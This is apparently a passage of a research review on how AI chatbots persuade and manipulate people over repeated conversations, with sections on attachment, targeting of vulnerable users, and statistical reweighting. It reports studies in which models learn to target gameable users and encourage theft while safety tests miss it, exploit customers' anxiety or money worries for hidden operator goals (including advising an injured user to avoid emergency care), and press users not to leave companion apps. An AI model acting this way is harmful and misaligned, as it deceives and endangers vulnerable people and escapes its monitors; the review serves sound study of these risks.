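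The effect on opinions seems to fade quickly at first and then slowly. If 60% of what was left disappeared every month, almost nothing would remain after ten months, but about 14% did. This comparison is rough because the two projects used different models and issues. Hackenburg and colleagues also argue that an effect lasting for months is hard to explain by participants saying what they thought the researchers wanted to hear.

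Someone who talks to a chatbot every evening never goes ten months without a conversation, so its influence on her depends on how much of last night's effect remains and how much tonight's conversation adds. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or compound it.

### A month with a friendlier or colder chatbot

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), mostly from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, followed people through four weeks of conversations. They studied "relationship-seeking" chatbots, which joke, express emotions, claim to have had life experiences and show a personal interest in the user.

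The researchers adjusted this behaviour inside the model. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, called activations. The team trained another list, called a steering vector, on about 16,000 pairs of replies, one warm and one distant. Adding the vector to the activations makes warm replies more likely, and subtracting it makes distant ones more likely. The altered model works with *a* + λ*v*, where *a* is the activations at one layer of the model, *v* is the vector and λ is the dose. The team tested Llama 3.1, an openly available model from Meta, at doses of −1, −0.5, 0 (which leaves the model unchanged), 0.5 and 1.

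Written instructions would have been simpler than steering, but users can override them. When simulated users asked for a different style halfway through a conversation, models with written instructions shifted by about 4 points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, compared with less than 0.25 for steered models.

The main trial enrolled 2,028 UK adults through Prolific, matched to the census on age, gender and race. They talked to their chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday, for a total of 20 conversations. The team randomly assigned each person to one of the five doses and to either emotional and personal topics or debates about UK policy. It also randomised whether the chatbot could remember earlier conversations. In a separate trial, 1,506 other people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

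In Kirk and colleagues' main trial, 1,820 of the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation (91%) reached the end. Fang and colleagues kept only 39% of the people who enrolled in their four-week study. Kirk and colleagues paid £12 an hour plus bonuses for completed weeks, which may explain part of the difference. So dropout is a less serious obstacle to long studies than it first appears, at least among ordinary paid participants.

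### What changed over the four weeks

Most of the results compare people given a relationship-seeking chatbot (λ above 0) with people given a relationship-avoiding one (λ below 0). The study assigned the versions at random, so any difference between these groups is an effect of the chatbot's style. The table gives the differences in points on scales from 0 to 100.

| Participants' rating | Average difference over the month | How the difference changed |
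|---|---|---|
| The chatbot is engaging | 7.4 | Shrank from 11 to 4 |
| The chatbot is helpful | 0.2 (not detectable) | No detectable change |
| I feel understood and connected | 10.3 | Shrank |
| The chatbot is more like a friend than a tool | 14.5 | No detectable change after the first week |
| I am sad that this week's conversations are over | 6.0 | Grew |

The friendlier versions lost most of their lead in engagingness. Their ratings fell by 0.17 points per session as people got used to the warmth, which explains about half of the loss. The rest came from the colder versions, whose ratings rose by 0.19 points per session as people came to like a plain, formal chatbot better.

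Kirk and colleagues use the question about sadness as their main measure of attachment and call it separation distress. Separation distress rose by about 1.9 points a week on average across all five versions, and faster with the friendlier ones. From the first week to the fourth, the gap between friendly and cold versions grew by roughly 3 points, a small change that is only just statistically significant. Participants became sadder to stop talking to the friendlier chatbots even as those chatbots lost much of their appeal.

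The rise in distress came mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot for good. It could reflect a bond that had grown over the month, or a reaction to the ending that would have been similar after two weeks. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by randomly assigning people to stop after one, two or four weeks and comparing how sad each group was on its last day.

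People who discussed emotional matters also reported relying on the chatbot more than people who debated policy, and this gap grew from 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth. The gap in how comfortable they felt sharing personal thoughts grew from 4 points to 9. The reliance measure is the closest of these outcomes to influence because it includes a question about using the chatbot's information or acting on its advice. But the greater reliance may reflect more usable advice rather than a greater willingness to be led, since advice about a quarrel with one's sister is easier to act on than a debate about housing policy.

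Attachment peaked at the moderate dose of 0.5 and was lower at 1, perhaps because people found a very effusive model off-putting. The team compared their steered model with 100 others and estimated that the median model released in 2025 behaved like a dose of 0.28, which is closer to the peak than to either end of the scale. Despite this attachment, a month with the friendlier versions had no detectable effect on people's emotional or social health.

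Kirk and colleagues also fitted a separate trend for each participant. In 23% of cases, sadness at stopping rose while liking fell, a pattern they describe as a signal of dependency. This classification uses only the direction of each trend, so even someone whose sadness rose by two points and whose liking fell by one would count.

The comparison between groups is more informative. For every 23 people who used a friendlier version of the AI instead of a colder one, one more showed the pattern. For every 11 people who had emotional conversations with a friendlier version, one more showed it than among people who debated policy with a colder version.

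The main paper does not show whether lonely people responded differently, although the researchers measured loneliness before the first conversation. They also sorted participants into AI enthusiasts and sceptics. Their results held when they adjusted for this, but the adjustment doesn't show whether the effect is larger in one group than the other.

Before the trial, 4% of participants, or about 80 people, used AI every day for company or emotional support. That averages about 16 of these heaviest users for each of the five doses, which is too few for a useful estimate.

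### Comparing one conversation with twenty

The month-long trial shows how the effect of friendliness changed over time, but it can't isolate the effect of repetition because everyone in it was supposed to have the same number of conversations. Kirk and colleagues therefore compared it with the single-session trial.

Their best evidence is a behavioural test. At the end, participants could say goodbye to the chatbot or finish immediately. Their pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra money. After a month, 44% said goodbye. The odds were about twice as high as after a single session, which implies that roughly 28% said goodbye after one session. In both trials, participants made this choice at the end of a session with the chatbot, so the timing was comparable.

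The researchers did not randomly assign people to the two trials, which they say rules out a causal conclusion. People willing to sign up for a month of daily chats may have liked chatbots more from the start. Those who finished had also put hours into the study and may have wanted to end it properly. Saying goodbye was not always a sign of affection, since people with the coldest version also did so at a high rate. Afterwards, 16% of them felt more negative about the chatbot, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

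Another result seems to be stronger evidence that effects build up over repeated conversations. After a month, people who had used the friendlier versions were 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future than people who had used the colder ones. In the single-session trial, the difference was 1.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

Unlike the goodbye test, this comparison doesn't separate how much the effect builds up over repeated conversations from how long it lasts. People in the long trial answered on the day of their twentieth conversation, while those in the short trial answered about a month after their only one. A single conversation might have had the same effect on the day and then worn off. Measuring intentions again a month after the long trial ended would have made the comparison fairer.

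### Four weekly debates about the same topic

The Talk2AI project comes closer to studying repeated persuasion, because each participant discussed one topic for the whole study. In *Talk2AI*, Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues (2026) recruited Italian adults for four weekly ten-turn chats about climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics. They randomly assigned each person to one of four language models and kept that model the same throughout. Of 2,644 people who registered, 814 completed all four chats, and the researchers kept 770 after quality checks.

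After every chat, participants rated from 1 to 100 how strongly they still held their initial position and how much they felt the conversation had changed their views. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026) analysed the data and found that conviction stayed largely stable. People who began highly convinced rarely drifted to low conviction. Ratings of felt opinion change moved more.

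The stable ratings are only weak evidence against accumulation because the study had no control group. Every participant discussed the assigned topic with a language model, so we can't tell how their convictions would have changed over the same four weeks without those chats. Participants also didn't rate their conviction until after the first chat. If that chat lowered conviction by ten points and the next three had no further effect, the ratings would still look stable.

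The finding of stability is also weaker than it sounds. The researchers sorted ratings into five bands, one of which runs from just above 60 to just below 90, so a person who falls from 88 to 62 stays in the same band. People remained in their band more often than they would have if their later ratings had been shuffled at random. This shows that a person's ratings resemble each other from week to week, which would still be true if everyone's conviction were slowly falling. Across all the ratings, the median change between sessions was about 10 points, up or down.

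The models in Talk2AI had instructions to point out fallacies in the participant's opening argument, keep their replies short and not let the participant change the subject, but not to win anyone over. On-screen prompts encouraged participants to challenge the model. A debate like this may even teach people to resist, whereas a manipulative chatbot would discourage critical thinking. Four weeks of argument did not produce wholesale conversions, but Talk2AI doesn't show whether a model trying to persuade people would shift their views further with each conversation.

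The analysis paper's title overstates the findings by claiming that language models can persuade "only psychologically susceptible humans". People who trusted language models more reported more opinion change, but without a control group, these reports show only who felt influenced. Carrillo and colleagues treat this self-rating as a person's sense of having been influenced rather than as a measure of lasting belief change.

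*When LLMs Manipulate* (Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues, 2026) reports that people recovered 28% more slowly after three or more manipulative interactions, but the evidence is weak. The study had only 120 participants, recruited through academic mailing lists and online professional communities. All of them did twelve tasks, and four of the five conditions were manipulative, so it is unclear who could have had fewer than three manipulative interactions. The recovery rates come from a fitted model of how influence spreads and fades, not directly from participants' answers. The paper also gives an effect size of 0.41 for its main result, but the reported test statistic implies about 0.19.

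### Why the effect might grow or fade

A chatbot could become more persuasive over time if people come to trust it. Someone who gets sound advice about train times and recipes for three weeks may not check its advice about a supplement in the fourth. Carrillo and colleagues cite research in which people's earlier trust in AI advice affected how much they trusted it later. But a bad mistake in the first week might make the same person doubt good advice in the fourth.

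The more a person discloses, the better a persuader can tailor an appeal to them. If a man tells a chatbot that he is afraid of losing his job, it can build its appeal around that fear. In the month-long trial, participants rated their comfort with sharing personal thoughts at 68 out of 100 on average across all versions of the chatbot. They were willing to confide in it even when it was not warm and they had not used it for long.

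Memory could make a chatbot's influence accumulate, since a chatbot that remembers can return to the same weak point every night. But giving the chatbot a memory had no detectable effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful people found it, and Kirk and colleagues describe the effects of memory overall as mostly null. Participants did notice the memory, rating the chatbot's recall at 84 out of 100 with memory and 33 without. Among people whose chatbot had no memory, the friendlier versions seemed to remember more than the colder ones, so a model could appear to know its user well without storing anything. These results concern an ordinary conversational memory, and a system that used its notes to choose manipulative tactics might have a different effect.

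Attachment could also strengthen emotional pressure, as De Freitas expects for companion apps. The month-long trial measured attachment but did not test whether anyone could exploit it.

Other processes work against this build-up. People get used to a style, as the falling ratings of the friendlier chatbots show, and an urgent warning may sound routine a few days later. They may also learn to recognise a tactic, as the young adults in the phishing experiment apparently did.

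A persuader can also run out of new material and of room to change people's views. In the expert-persuader experiments, the effect rose with the logarithm of the number of checkable claims, so going from 10 claims to 20 was associated with about the same gain as going from 20 to 40. If this holds across sessions, a second conversation about an issue would add less than the first, even if all its claims were new. AI's lead over human persuaders was 3.7 points among people who already leaned towards the side it argued for, and 8.7 among those who leaned less towards it. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because the first group had less room to change. If so, a month of successful persuasion would leave everyone with less room too.

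Between conversations with a chatbot, a user may mention one of its claims to a colleague who dismisses it. Someone with nobody to ask lacks this correction, so long-term exposure could affect isolated people differently from the participants who supply most of the data.

### Attachment and political belief

The balance between these processes may differ from one outcome to another. Attachment depends on the relationship itself, so it can grow over twenty conversations to a level that a single conversation cannot produce. A political belief also depends on newspapers, family, past votes and other things the chatbot does not control. A user may become fonder of a chatbot every week while her view on immigration stays where it was after their first argument, or drifts back toward what it was before.

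One belief in the month-long trial did appear to grow stronger with repeated conversations. Participants who had used the friendlier versions for a month scored 4.9 points higher on the belief that AI is actually conscious than those who had used the colder ones. Among people who had a single session, the difference a month later was 0.9 points, not distinguishable from zero. This comparison has the same timing problem as the one about future companionship. Beliefs about AI consciousness may also be unusually easy for a chatbot to shift, because people can treat its daily talk about its feelings as evidence, though poor evidence, that it has them. Such talk gives them no similar reason to change their views on unrelated subjects such as taxation.

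Kirk and colleagues also collected data on persuasion. Each week, participants discussed moral dilemmas with the chatbot and talked about giving part of a £5 bonus to charity. In the policy debates, the chatbot argued for one side and participants rated their support before and after. They leave the results on influence to a separate manuscript. Because the team randomised the chatbot's friendliness, these data can show whether a chatbot that people have grown attached to also changes their minds more, and whether that advantage is larger in the fourth week than in the first.

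The attachment findings are more relevant to tactics that exploit the relationship, such as companion apps making users feel guilty for saying goodbye, than to political persuasion. If users' sadness at parting grows over a month, those tactics may work better after a month than at first, even if the app is no better at winning an argument. The findings alone therefore do not justify raising a single-conversation estimate of political persuasion.

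## Do AI models behave differently towards people who reveal a vulnerability?

Researchers can compare how susceptible two people are only if they expose both to the same attempt at influence. Outside the laboratory, a chatbot's attempts vary from person to person because it writes each reply in response to what the person has just said. A woman who mentions that she hasn't slept since her husband left may get a different sales pitch than a woman who asks the same question without mentioning this.

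If a model behaves differently towards people who reveal a vulnerability, a study that excludes distressed people misses part of the model's behaviour as well as the people themselves. Measuring how susceptible they are would not be enough to work out how strongly the model influences them, because it would have responded to them differently.

Suppose a scare tactic moves anyone who hears it by 5 points. A model that uses it on 10% of ordinary users moves them by 0.5 points on average. If the model uses it on 40% of distressed users, it moves them by 2 points on average, four times as much, even though they are no more susceptible. If the tactic also moves distressed users by 10 points instead of 5, the average rises to 4 points. A researcher who knew only that distressed people were twice as susceptible would double the 0.5 points for ordinary users and predict 1 point.

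Recruiting vulnerable people solves this problem only if the conversation gives them a reason to reveal their situation. Lonely people may well have taken part in the Google DeepMind finance experiments, but someone dividing an imaginary £1,000 between two funds has little reason to mention that she lives alone. If she didn't, the model would have treated her like everyone else.

### How training can teach a model to target a few users

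Companies can train models on free feedback from users, such as a thumbs-up. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when some users reward replies that are bad for them. They ran a simulation in which language models played all the users.

The team started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that already had safety training. In one set of conversations, modelled on therapy, a second copy of Llama played users tempted by gambling, drinking, theft and other harmful behaviour, and rated each of the first model's replies from 1 to 10. They then trained the first model to write more replies like the top-rated sixteenth and fewer like the bottom-rated sixteenth, and repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped rising.

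Some of the simulated users were "gameable", meaning a harmful reply could win their approval. Their profiles described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other profiles described independent people. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while still giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. Encouraging everyone would have lowered its ratings from the other 98%, so it scored highest by identifying the gameable users and encouraging only them.

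In one example, a pharmacist who trusts the chatbot completely wants to sell medication from her workplace to pay for lottery tickets. The trained model calls her plan clever and advises her to watch the inventory so nobody notices.

Profiles that call someone gullible may make targeting easy, so the team also tested less obvious cues, this time with half the users gameable. In one version, the only difference between the profiles was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned the harmful behaviour even faster. A model can therefore learn to target a group without any concept of vulnerability, as long as some detail about the users correlates with their ratings. With real users, that detail might be a phrase common among teenagers.

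In another version, both groups opened with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only from the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with other users. The model would therefore mistakenly manipulate some people who are not vulnerable.

Standard safety tests missed the targeting. After training in which 2% of users were gameable, the model scored the same as the original model on tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). These tests probably contained nothing that marked a user as gameable, and an experiment on people that leaves out the targeted group could miss the behaviour for the same reason. When Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety data into the training, the test scores improved, but harmful replies in the therapy conversations remained almost as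 common.

The researchers decided in advance that some of their simulated users would reward harmful replies, and simulated users may not behave like real people. The experiment shows that training on user feedback can teach a model to target users who reward harmful replies, if such users exist. It doesn't show that any released model has learned to do this.

A model may also treat sad people differently without any training on exploitable users. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, trained five models to sound warmer and found that their error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points. The warm models were also more likely to agree with a user's false beliefs, particularly when the user expressed sadness. A study of cheerful users would understate this change in treatment, although it is not manipulation in the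 sense of steering the user towards a goal.

### Testing the effect of one sentence

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, looked for targeting in existing models. They studied assistants on company websites, where the company (the operator) can write instructions that customers never see. In one case, a customer tells an airline's assistant that she is very short of money and asks whether to accept a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. When the model had no hidden goal, it recommended the refund in all 20 attempts. When the operator instructed it to promote the voucher, it gave her lack of money as a reason to take the voucher.

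The team wrote 540 everyday decisions, each with two options, in 12 areas including health, housing and travel. They first asked each of 15 models 20 times which option it would recommend, and kept a decision only if the model recommended one option clearly more often than the other. They then made the less recommended option the operator's goal, so any rise in recommendations for it had to come from the operator's instructions.

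Every customer message contained one sentence about the customer's situation. For each message disclosing a vulnerability, the researchers wrote a control message that differed only in that sentence, which stated the opposite. For instance, they paired a message from an anxious customer with one from a customer who felt calm. The models answered each message twice under five sets of instructions, ranging from no goal to a goal they had to hide, which produced 619,600 replies.

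Two other language models judged whether each reply pushed the customer towards the goal and whether it exploited her disclosure. A reply counted as exploitative if it used her situation as a reason to choose that option, to decide immediately or to stop asking other people. Replies that only expressed sympathy did not count as exploitative.

The main measure is a difference-in-differences:

*τ* = (*E*<sub>goal, vulnerable</sub> − *E*<sub>no goal, vulnerable</sub>) − (*E*<sub>goal, control</sub> − *E*<sub>no goal, control</sub>)

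Here *E* is the percentage of replies that exploit the customer's sentence. Suppose that giving a model a goal raises *E* from 3% to 20% for anxious customers and from 2% to 12% for calm customers. The measure is then (20 − 3) − (12 − 2) = 7 points. The subtraction removes the effects of the model's habits when it has no goal and of any general pushiness that affects both kinds of customer equally.

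The table gives the results for instructions that state the goal without asking the model to hide it. Anyone can download the open-source models, while the closed-source models run on their developers' servers.

| What the customer disclosed | Nine open-source models (points) | Six closed-source models (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling very anxious | +6.7 | +8.7 |
| Having very little money | +10.4 | +9.0 |
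| Not understanding the subject | −3.4 | −6.8 |
| Having nobody to talk the decision over with | 0.0 | −0.6 (not detectable) |

For the open-source models, the 95% confidence interval for the effect is 5.2 to 8.2 points for anxiety and 8.3 to 12.4 points for lack of money. These effects are substantial, given that only about 9% of the same models' replies were exploitative pushes, counting both replies with no goal and replies with an openly stated one.

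The effects also depended on what the operator wanted. In the open-source models, anxiety raised exploitation by 14.5 points when the goal was to get the customer to choose a costlier or faster option, but by only 1.7 when the gowas to get them to skip a protection. Being short of money raised it by 5.7 points for the costlier or faster option and 12.7 for skipping a protection. This fits the tactics the models usually used, which were to offer anxious people emotional relief and to tell people short of money that they would be saving or investing.

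Some scenarios had high stakes. In one, a customer had hit her head, felt unwell and said she was anxious, and the operator's goal was to keep her away from the emergency department. Gemini-3.6-Flash told her that since she was so overwhelmed, the best thing was to sleep it off at home.

Having a goal made models more exploitative towards customers who don't understand the subject, but the figure for these customers is negative because the increase was even larger among customers who said they did understand. A model can also exploit confidence, for example by telling someone that a person with her experience hardly needs a second opinion.

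Having nobody to talk to is the disclosure closest to loneliness, so the lack of an effect is evidence against the idea that models automatically exploit isolated people. Models can still treat these customers differently even when the rates are equal. When models did exploit this disclosure, they most often offered themselves as someone the customer could rely on, which may affect a lonely person very differently from an argument about price.

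### Differences between models and over a conversation

Twelve of the 15 models exploited distress or money worries more than they did the matched controls. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol pushed the operator's goal in at most 2.1% of replies under any instructions. When the instructions stated the goal openly, GPT-4.1-mini, an older OpenAI model, pushed it in 66.9% of replies, and the three Gemini models did so in 86.5% to 91.4%. Researchers who measure how one model treats distressed people therefore can't assume that the next model will treat them the same way.

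The operator's instructions also changed these effects. When the operator offered the open-source models points for success and told them to consider the customer's fears, the effect of anxiety rose to 11.6 points. When the operator told them to hide the goal and sound neutral, the effect of anxiety fell to 0.4 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The effect of having little money, however, stayed at 10.2 points.

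Automated monitoring may understate exploitation among the people it affects most. Jiang and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise exploitative replies. For replies from open-source models, their best classifier missed 28.6% of the exploitative ones sent to customers short of money, compared with 10.4% of those sent to matched controls. The researchers suggest that comforting and exploitative sentences are hard to tell apart because they share most of their words. The language models that labelled the data also agreed less about exploitation than about pushing, although their combined labels closely matched those of two human annotators.

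These customers sent only one message, in English, about a choice between two options. A person in crisis may reveal her situation gradually, and the model's replies may change as she does. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) gives an example with Qwen 3 32B, which is from the same family as three of the models Jiang and colleagues tested. A user says that he is afraid to tell anyone about a traumatic experience, and he gradually withdraws further. The model encourages his plan to cut himself off, promises to be with him forever and misses a possible allusion to suicide. When the researchers limited certain activations inside the model, it still comforted him but directed him towards other people. This is one chosen conversation, so it shows that such replies are possible but not how common they are.

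None of these tests varied the user's age, so it is unknown whether models change their tactics when someone mentions homework or a school exam. There are therefore no estimates of how susceptible minors are to a manipulative chatbot or how models would treat them.

### Goodbyes in companion apps

Some manipulative behaviour depends on the product and the moment, and occurs even when the user reveals nothing about herself. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp audited six companion apps in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025). They had GPT-4o play the user, chat casually for four exchanges and then say goodbye, 200 times per app, and classified the replies by hand.

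PolyBuzz responded manipulatively to 59% of goodbyes, Talkie to 57%, Replika to 31%, Character.ai to 26.5% and Chai to 13.5%, an average of 37.4%. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon.

The simulated users were not told to appear lonely or distressed, so the audit can't show whether the apps press harder on people who do. But an experiment in which a general-purpose chatbot argues about tax policy would include no such farewells, even if half its participants were lonely. Heavy users may also trigger the apps' pressure more often. Real users said goodbye in 12% of conversations with Flourish and 23% of those with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and longer conversations were more likely to include a goodbye.

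The team tested whether the tactics work on 1,161 American adults, with an average age of 42, recruited through an online panel. Each person talked to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies. After a neutral farewell, people on average stayed for 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages. When the chatbot hinted that it had one more thing to say, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. When it said that it existed solely for them and begged them not to leave, they stayed for 42 seconds and sent 0.93 messages.

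Part of this increase may be politeness, because a question or a plea invites an answer more than a neutral goodbye does. In a sample of people who kept writing after a manipulative farewell, 75% repeated that they were leaving. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the hint, and anger explained some of the extra messages after every manipulative reply, but enjoyment did not explain why participants stayed.

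Guilt explained none of the effect. The researchers had expected this, because people rarely feel guilty towards a chatbot they met 15 minutes ago. In a further experiment with 1,160 adults, the hint worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after 15. De Freitas and colleagues leave adolescents and long-term use to future research. Their experiments therefore tested the treatment on people with no attachment to the chatbot, although it was designed for people who have one.

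### Does the exploitation work?

Jiang and colleagues measured what the assistants wrote, not whether customers would follow the advice. Jiang and colleagues cite an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which advisers with hidden goals raised people's odds of choosing the worse option five- to eightfold. That result doesn't show whether a reply that exploits a customer's anxiety influences her more than one that only praises the product.

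How often a model uses manipulative tactics is an unreliable guide to how much it influences people, since Akbulut and colleagues found that more manipulative tactics did not bring a significantly larger change in policy beliefs. An anxious customer might welcome a shop chatbot's promise of relief, or she might be unsettled that it is using her anxiety to sell her something. If she reacts badly, a model that targets anxious people could influence them less than it influences calm ones.

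None of these studies randomly assigned both anxious and calm people to receive replies the model had written for either anxious or calm customers. In such an experiment, comparing the replies within each group would show how much the change in tactics matters, and comparing the groups on the same replies would show whether anxious people are more susceptible.

A model can also treat vulnerable people better than others. GPT-5.4-mini followed the operator's goal in 31.3% of replies, but the goal raised exploitation of customers short of money by 6.7 points less than it did for matched controls. The model advised one customer who was short of money not to pay for the seat selection the operator had told it to sell. An estimate of such a model's exploitation could be too high for people who mention money problems if it is based on people who don't.

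## When can an estimate be corrected for the people and durations left out?

An experiment with too few lonely participants can still give the right estimate for all of a chatbot's users. If researchers recorded which participants were lonely and know how common loneliness is among users, they can reweight the sample, counting lonely participants more heavily so that it resembles the user population. Reweighting can correct for a group that a study under-represents, but not for a group with no members in the sample or for a length of exposure that no participant had.

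Researchers first have to say exactly what they want to estimate, including for whom and after how much exposure. Statisticians call this quantity the estimand. An example is "the average change in support for a policy among all users aged 13 and over, after a month of daily chats." This is precise enough to show that a ten-minute experiment on adults does not measure it, whereas "the effect of the chatbot" is too vague to be an estimand.

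### Counting some participants more heavily

To carry a result over to the target population, researchers estimate the effect in each group, multiply it by that group's share of the target population, and add up the results:

Δ<sub>target</sub> = *p*<sub>1</sub>Δ<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub>Δ<sub>2</sub> + …

Here Δ<sub>1</sub> is the effect in the first group and *p*<sub>1</sub> is that group's share of the target population.

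In an invented example, lonely people make up 10% of a study's sample but 25% of users. A manipulative chat moves lonely people 16 points further than a neutral chat does, and everyone else 8 points further. The average effect is 8.8 points in the sample (0.10 × 16 + 0.90 × 8) and 10 points among users (0.25 × 16 + 0.75 × 8), so the uncorrected estimate is 1.2 points too low.

Weighting each participant gives the same corrected average. Each lonely participant counts 25/10 = 2.5 times, and everyone else counts 75/90 = 0.83 times. This reduces precision somewhat, because the average depends more on fewer people. With 100 lonely people in a sample of 1,000, the corrected average is about as precise as an ordinary average from 800 people. With only 10 of them lonely, each lonely person would have to count 25 times, and the corrected average would be about as precise as an ordinary average from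 147 people.

The correction also depends on what the average is for. Suppose the lonely quarter of users hold half of all conversations, and each conversation has the same effect as the one in the experiment. The average effect is then 12 points per conversation, but still 10 per user. A company worried about how many people its model could influence needs the figure per user. It also needs to survey its users about loneliness, since it cannot reliably infer this from their accounts. Researchers running the experiment must ask participants the same questions, which the Google DeepMind experiments did not do.

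*Study designs for extending causal inferences from a randomized trial* (2019) sets out the conditions under which such a calculation is valid. Besides a properly randomised experiment, it needs two assumptions about who took part. One is that the measured traits capture the relevant differences between participants and the target population:

*E*[*Y*<sup>a</sup> | *X*, *S* = 1] = *E*[*Y*<sup>a</sup> | *X*]

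*Y*<sup>a</sup> is the outcome a person would have under treatment *a*, such as a manipulative chat. *X* stands for the measured traits, and *S* = 1 means that the person took part. This assumption means that participants would respond, on average, like everyone in the target population with the same measured traits. The other assumption, positivity, is that every relevant kind of person had some chance of being in the study.

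Only traits related to how people respond need to be in *X*. The month-long trial of friendlier and colder chatbots matched its participants to the UK census on age, gender and race. This does not guarantee the right share of lonely people, and chatbot users are not a cross-section of the country. Positivity also applies to combinations of traits. A sample may include lonely people and people over 70 but no lonely people over 70. Ten yes-or-no traits make 1,024 combinations, so even a large study will have some gaps. Researchers usually fill these with a statistical model based on similar participants.

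Weighting cannot remove errors that affect everyone in the sample. *Sensitivity analysis using bias functions for studies extending inferences* (2019) points out that the calculation assumes that being invited to a study and taking part in it do not themselves change the outcome. Participants who know they are in a study may be warier than they would be at home, or more trusting if they assume the researchers have vetted the chatbot. A model may also treat lonely people differently once they reveal their loneliness, so the 16 points may not hold outside the study.

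### Lonely people who never volunteer

A lonely person who signs up to chat with strangers online may be quite unlike one who avoids all contact. If so, a person's level of loneliness is not enough to predict how they respond, and reweighting by loneliness uses the volunteers to represent people who are unlike them.

Suppose only half of the lonely users in the example would ever volunteer, and these volunteers move 16 points, as before. If the other half move 24 points, because they have nobody else to consult, the average is 20 among all lonely users and 11 among all users. Reweighting gave 10, which is too low but closer than the uncorrected 8.8.

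If the non-volunteers move only 4 points because they distrust everyone, the average is 10 among all lonely users and 8.5 among all users. The uncorrected figure of 8.8 is then closer to the truth than the corrected one. Reweighting can therefore make an estimate worse, even when the researchers measured loneliness well and know exactly how common it is.

One remedy is to learn more about the people who decline to take part. *Extending inferences from randomized participants to all eligible individuals* (Dahabreh, Robertson and colleagues, 2017) covers trials nested within a cohort, a larger group that researchers are already following, so they have information about the people who stayed out of the trial as well as those who joined. A chatbot company could do something similar by surveying a random sample of users and inviting all of them to an experiment. If the people who declined had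 fewer friends or trusted others less, the researchers could include those traits in the weights.

This works only if the recorded traits explain why people respond differently, and even then the people who ignore the survey remain unknown. As the paper's title suggests, the method covers only people who were eligible. It may cover an adult who saw the invitation and closed the page, if their traits were recorded, but not a fifteen-year-old whom the rules excluded.

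*Sensitivity analysis using bias functions for studies extending inferences* deals with the case where participants and non-participants differ even after researchers account for their measured traits. Researchers repeat the calculation with different assumed values for this difference instead of assuming it is zero. In the example, the average for all users falls by an eighth of a point for every point by which non-volunteers respond less than volunteers. The data don't show which value is right, but the calculation shows how much the estimate changes with it.

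### Why reweighting fails for minors

A participant's weight is her group's share of users divided by its share of the sample. If minors are 10% of users and 0% of the sample, this means dividing by zero, because the sample has no minors to count more heavily.

If adults make up 90% of users and minors 10%, and the effect on adults is 10 points, the average effect on all users is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × *m*, or 9 points plus a tenth of *m*, where *m* is the effect on minors. Recruiting another 100,000 adults would make the 9 more precise but would not help estimate *m*. Statisticians call the complete absence of a group, here minors, from the sample a violation of positivity.

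*Transportability without positivity* (Zivich, Edwards and colleagues, 2023) describes two common ways of dealing with such a gap. Researchers can narrow the target population, for example by reporting a result for adults only. That result may be correct, but a company with teenage users still has to decide what protection they need. Researchers can also leave the trait out of the calculation, but then they are assuming that the effect doesn't depend on it. Anyone who applies an adult figure to all users makes the same assumption.

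Zivich and colleagues tested both approaches on a trial in which they could check the answer. The trial compared a text message offering a home test kit for sexually transmitted infections, which people order online, with one offering a walk-in appointment for a test. The researchers deleted all the women from the data and tried to estimate the effect at a simulated clinic where 57% of the patients were women. Among the men, 53% of those offered a home kit took a test, compared with 21% of those offered an appointment. Home kits worked less well for women, so both approaches overestimated the benefit for the clinic.

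### Filling the gap with outside information

Zivich and colleagues propose an alternative called synthesis, which combines the trial data with a model built from outside knowledge. They fitted a statistical model to the men's data, then added two numbers to adjust it for women. One adjusts how likely women are to take a test after being offered an appointment, and the other adjusts how much difference the home kit makes. The trial of men contains no information about either number, so both have to come from other sources, such as other trials, observational studies or a panel of experts.

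The researchers drew these numbers 10,000 times from a range of plausible values and recalculated the effect each time, so that doubt about the numbers would carry through to the result. They tried several assumptions:

| What the researchers assumed about women | Result for the clinic |
|---|---|
| Certainly the same as men | Nearly the same overestimate as before |
| Probably similar to men, but possibly very different | Much less precise, but home kits still helped |
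| The true difference, taken from the deleted women | Nearly the right answer, but less precise |
| The true difference in the wrong direction | An overestimate |

The method recovered the right answer only when the researchers gave it information from the women they had deleted from the data. This shows that the arithmetic works, but not that researchers can find such information about a group that was never in the trial. Zivich and colleagues reply that the two simpler approaches also make an assumption about the missing group, since both are special cases of synthesis with the adjustment fixed at zero. A range of plausible adjustments is easier to defend than an unstated assumption of zero. It also shows the uncertainty, because a wider range of assumptions gives a wider range of results.

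The outside information on minors is poor. The experiment with three small robots doesn't give a usable ratio of the effect on children to the effect on adults, because the effect on adults might be zero.

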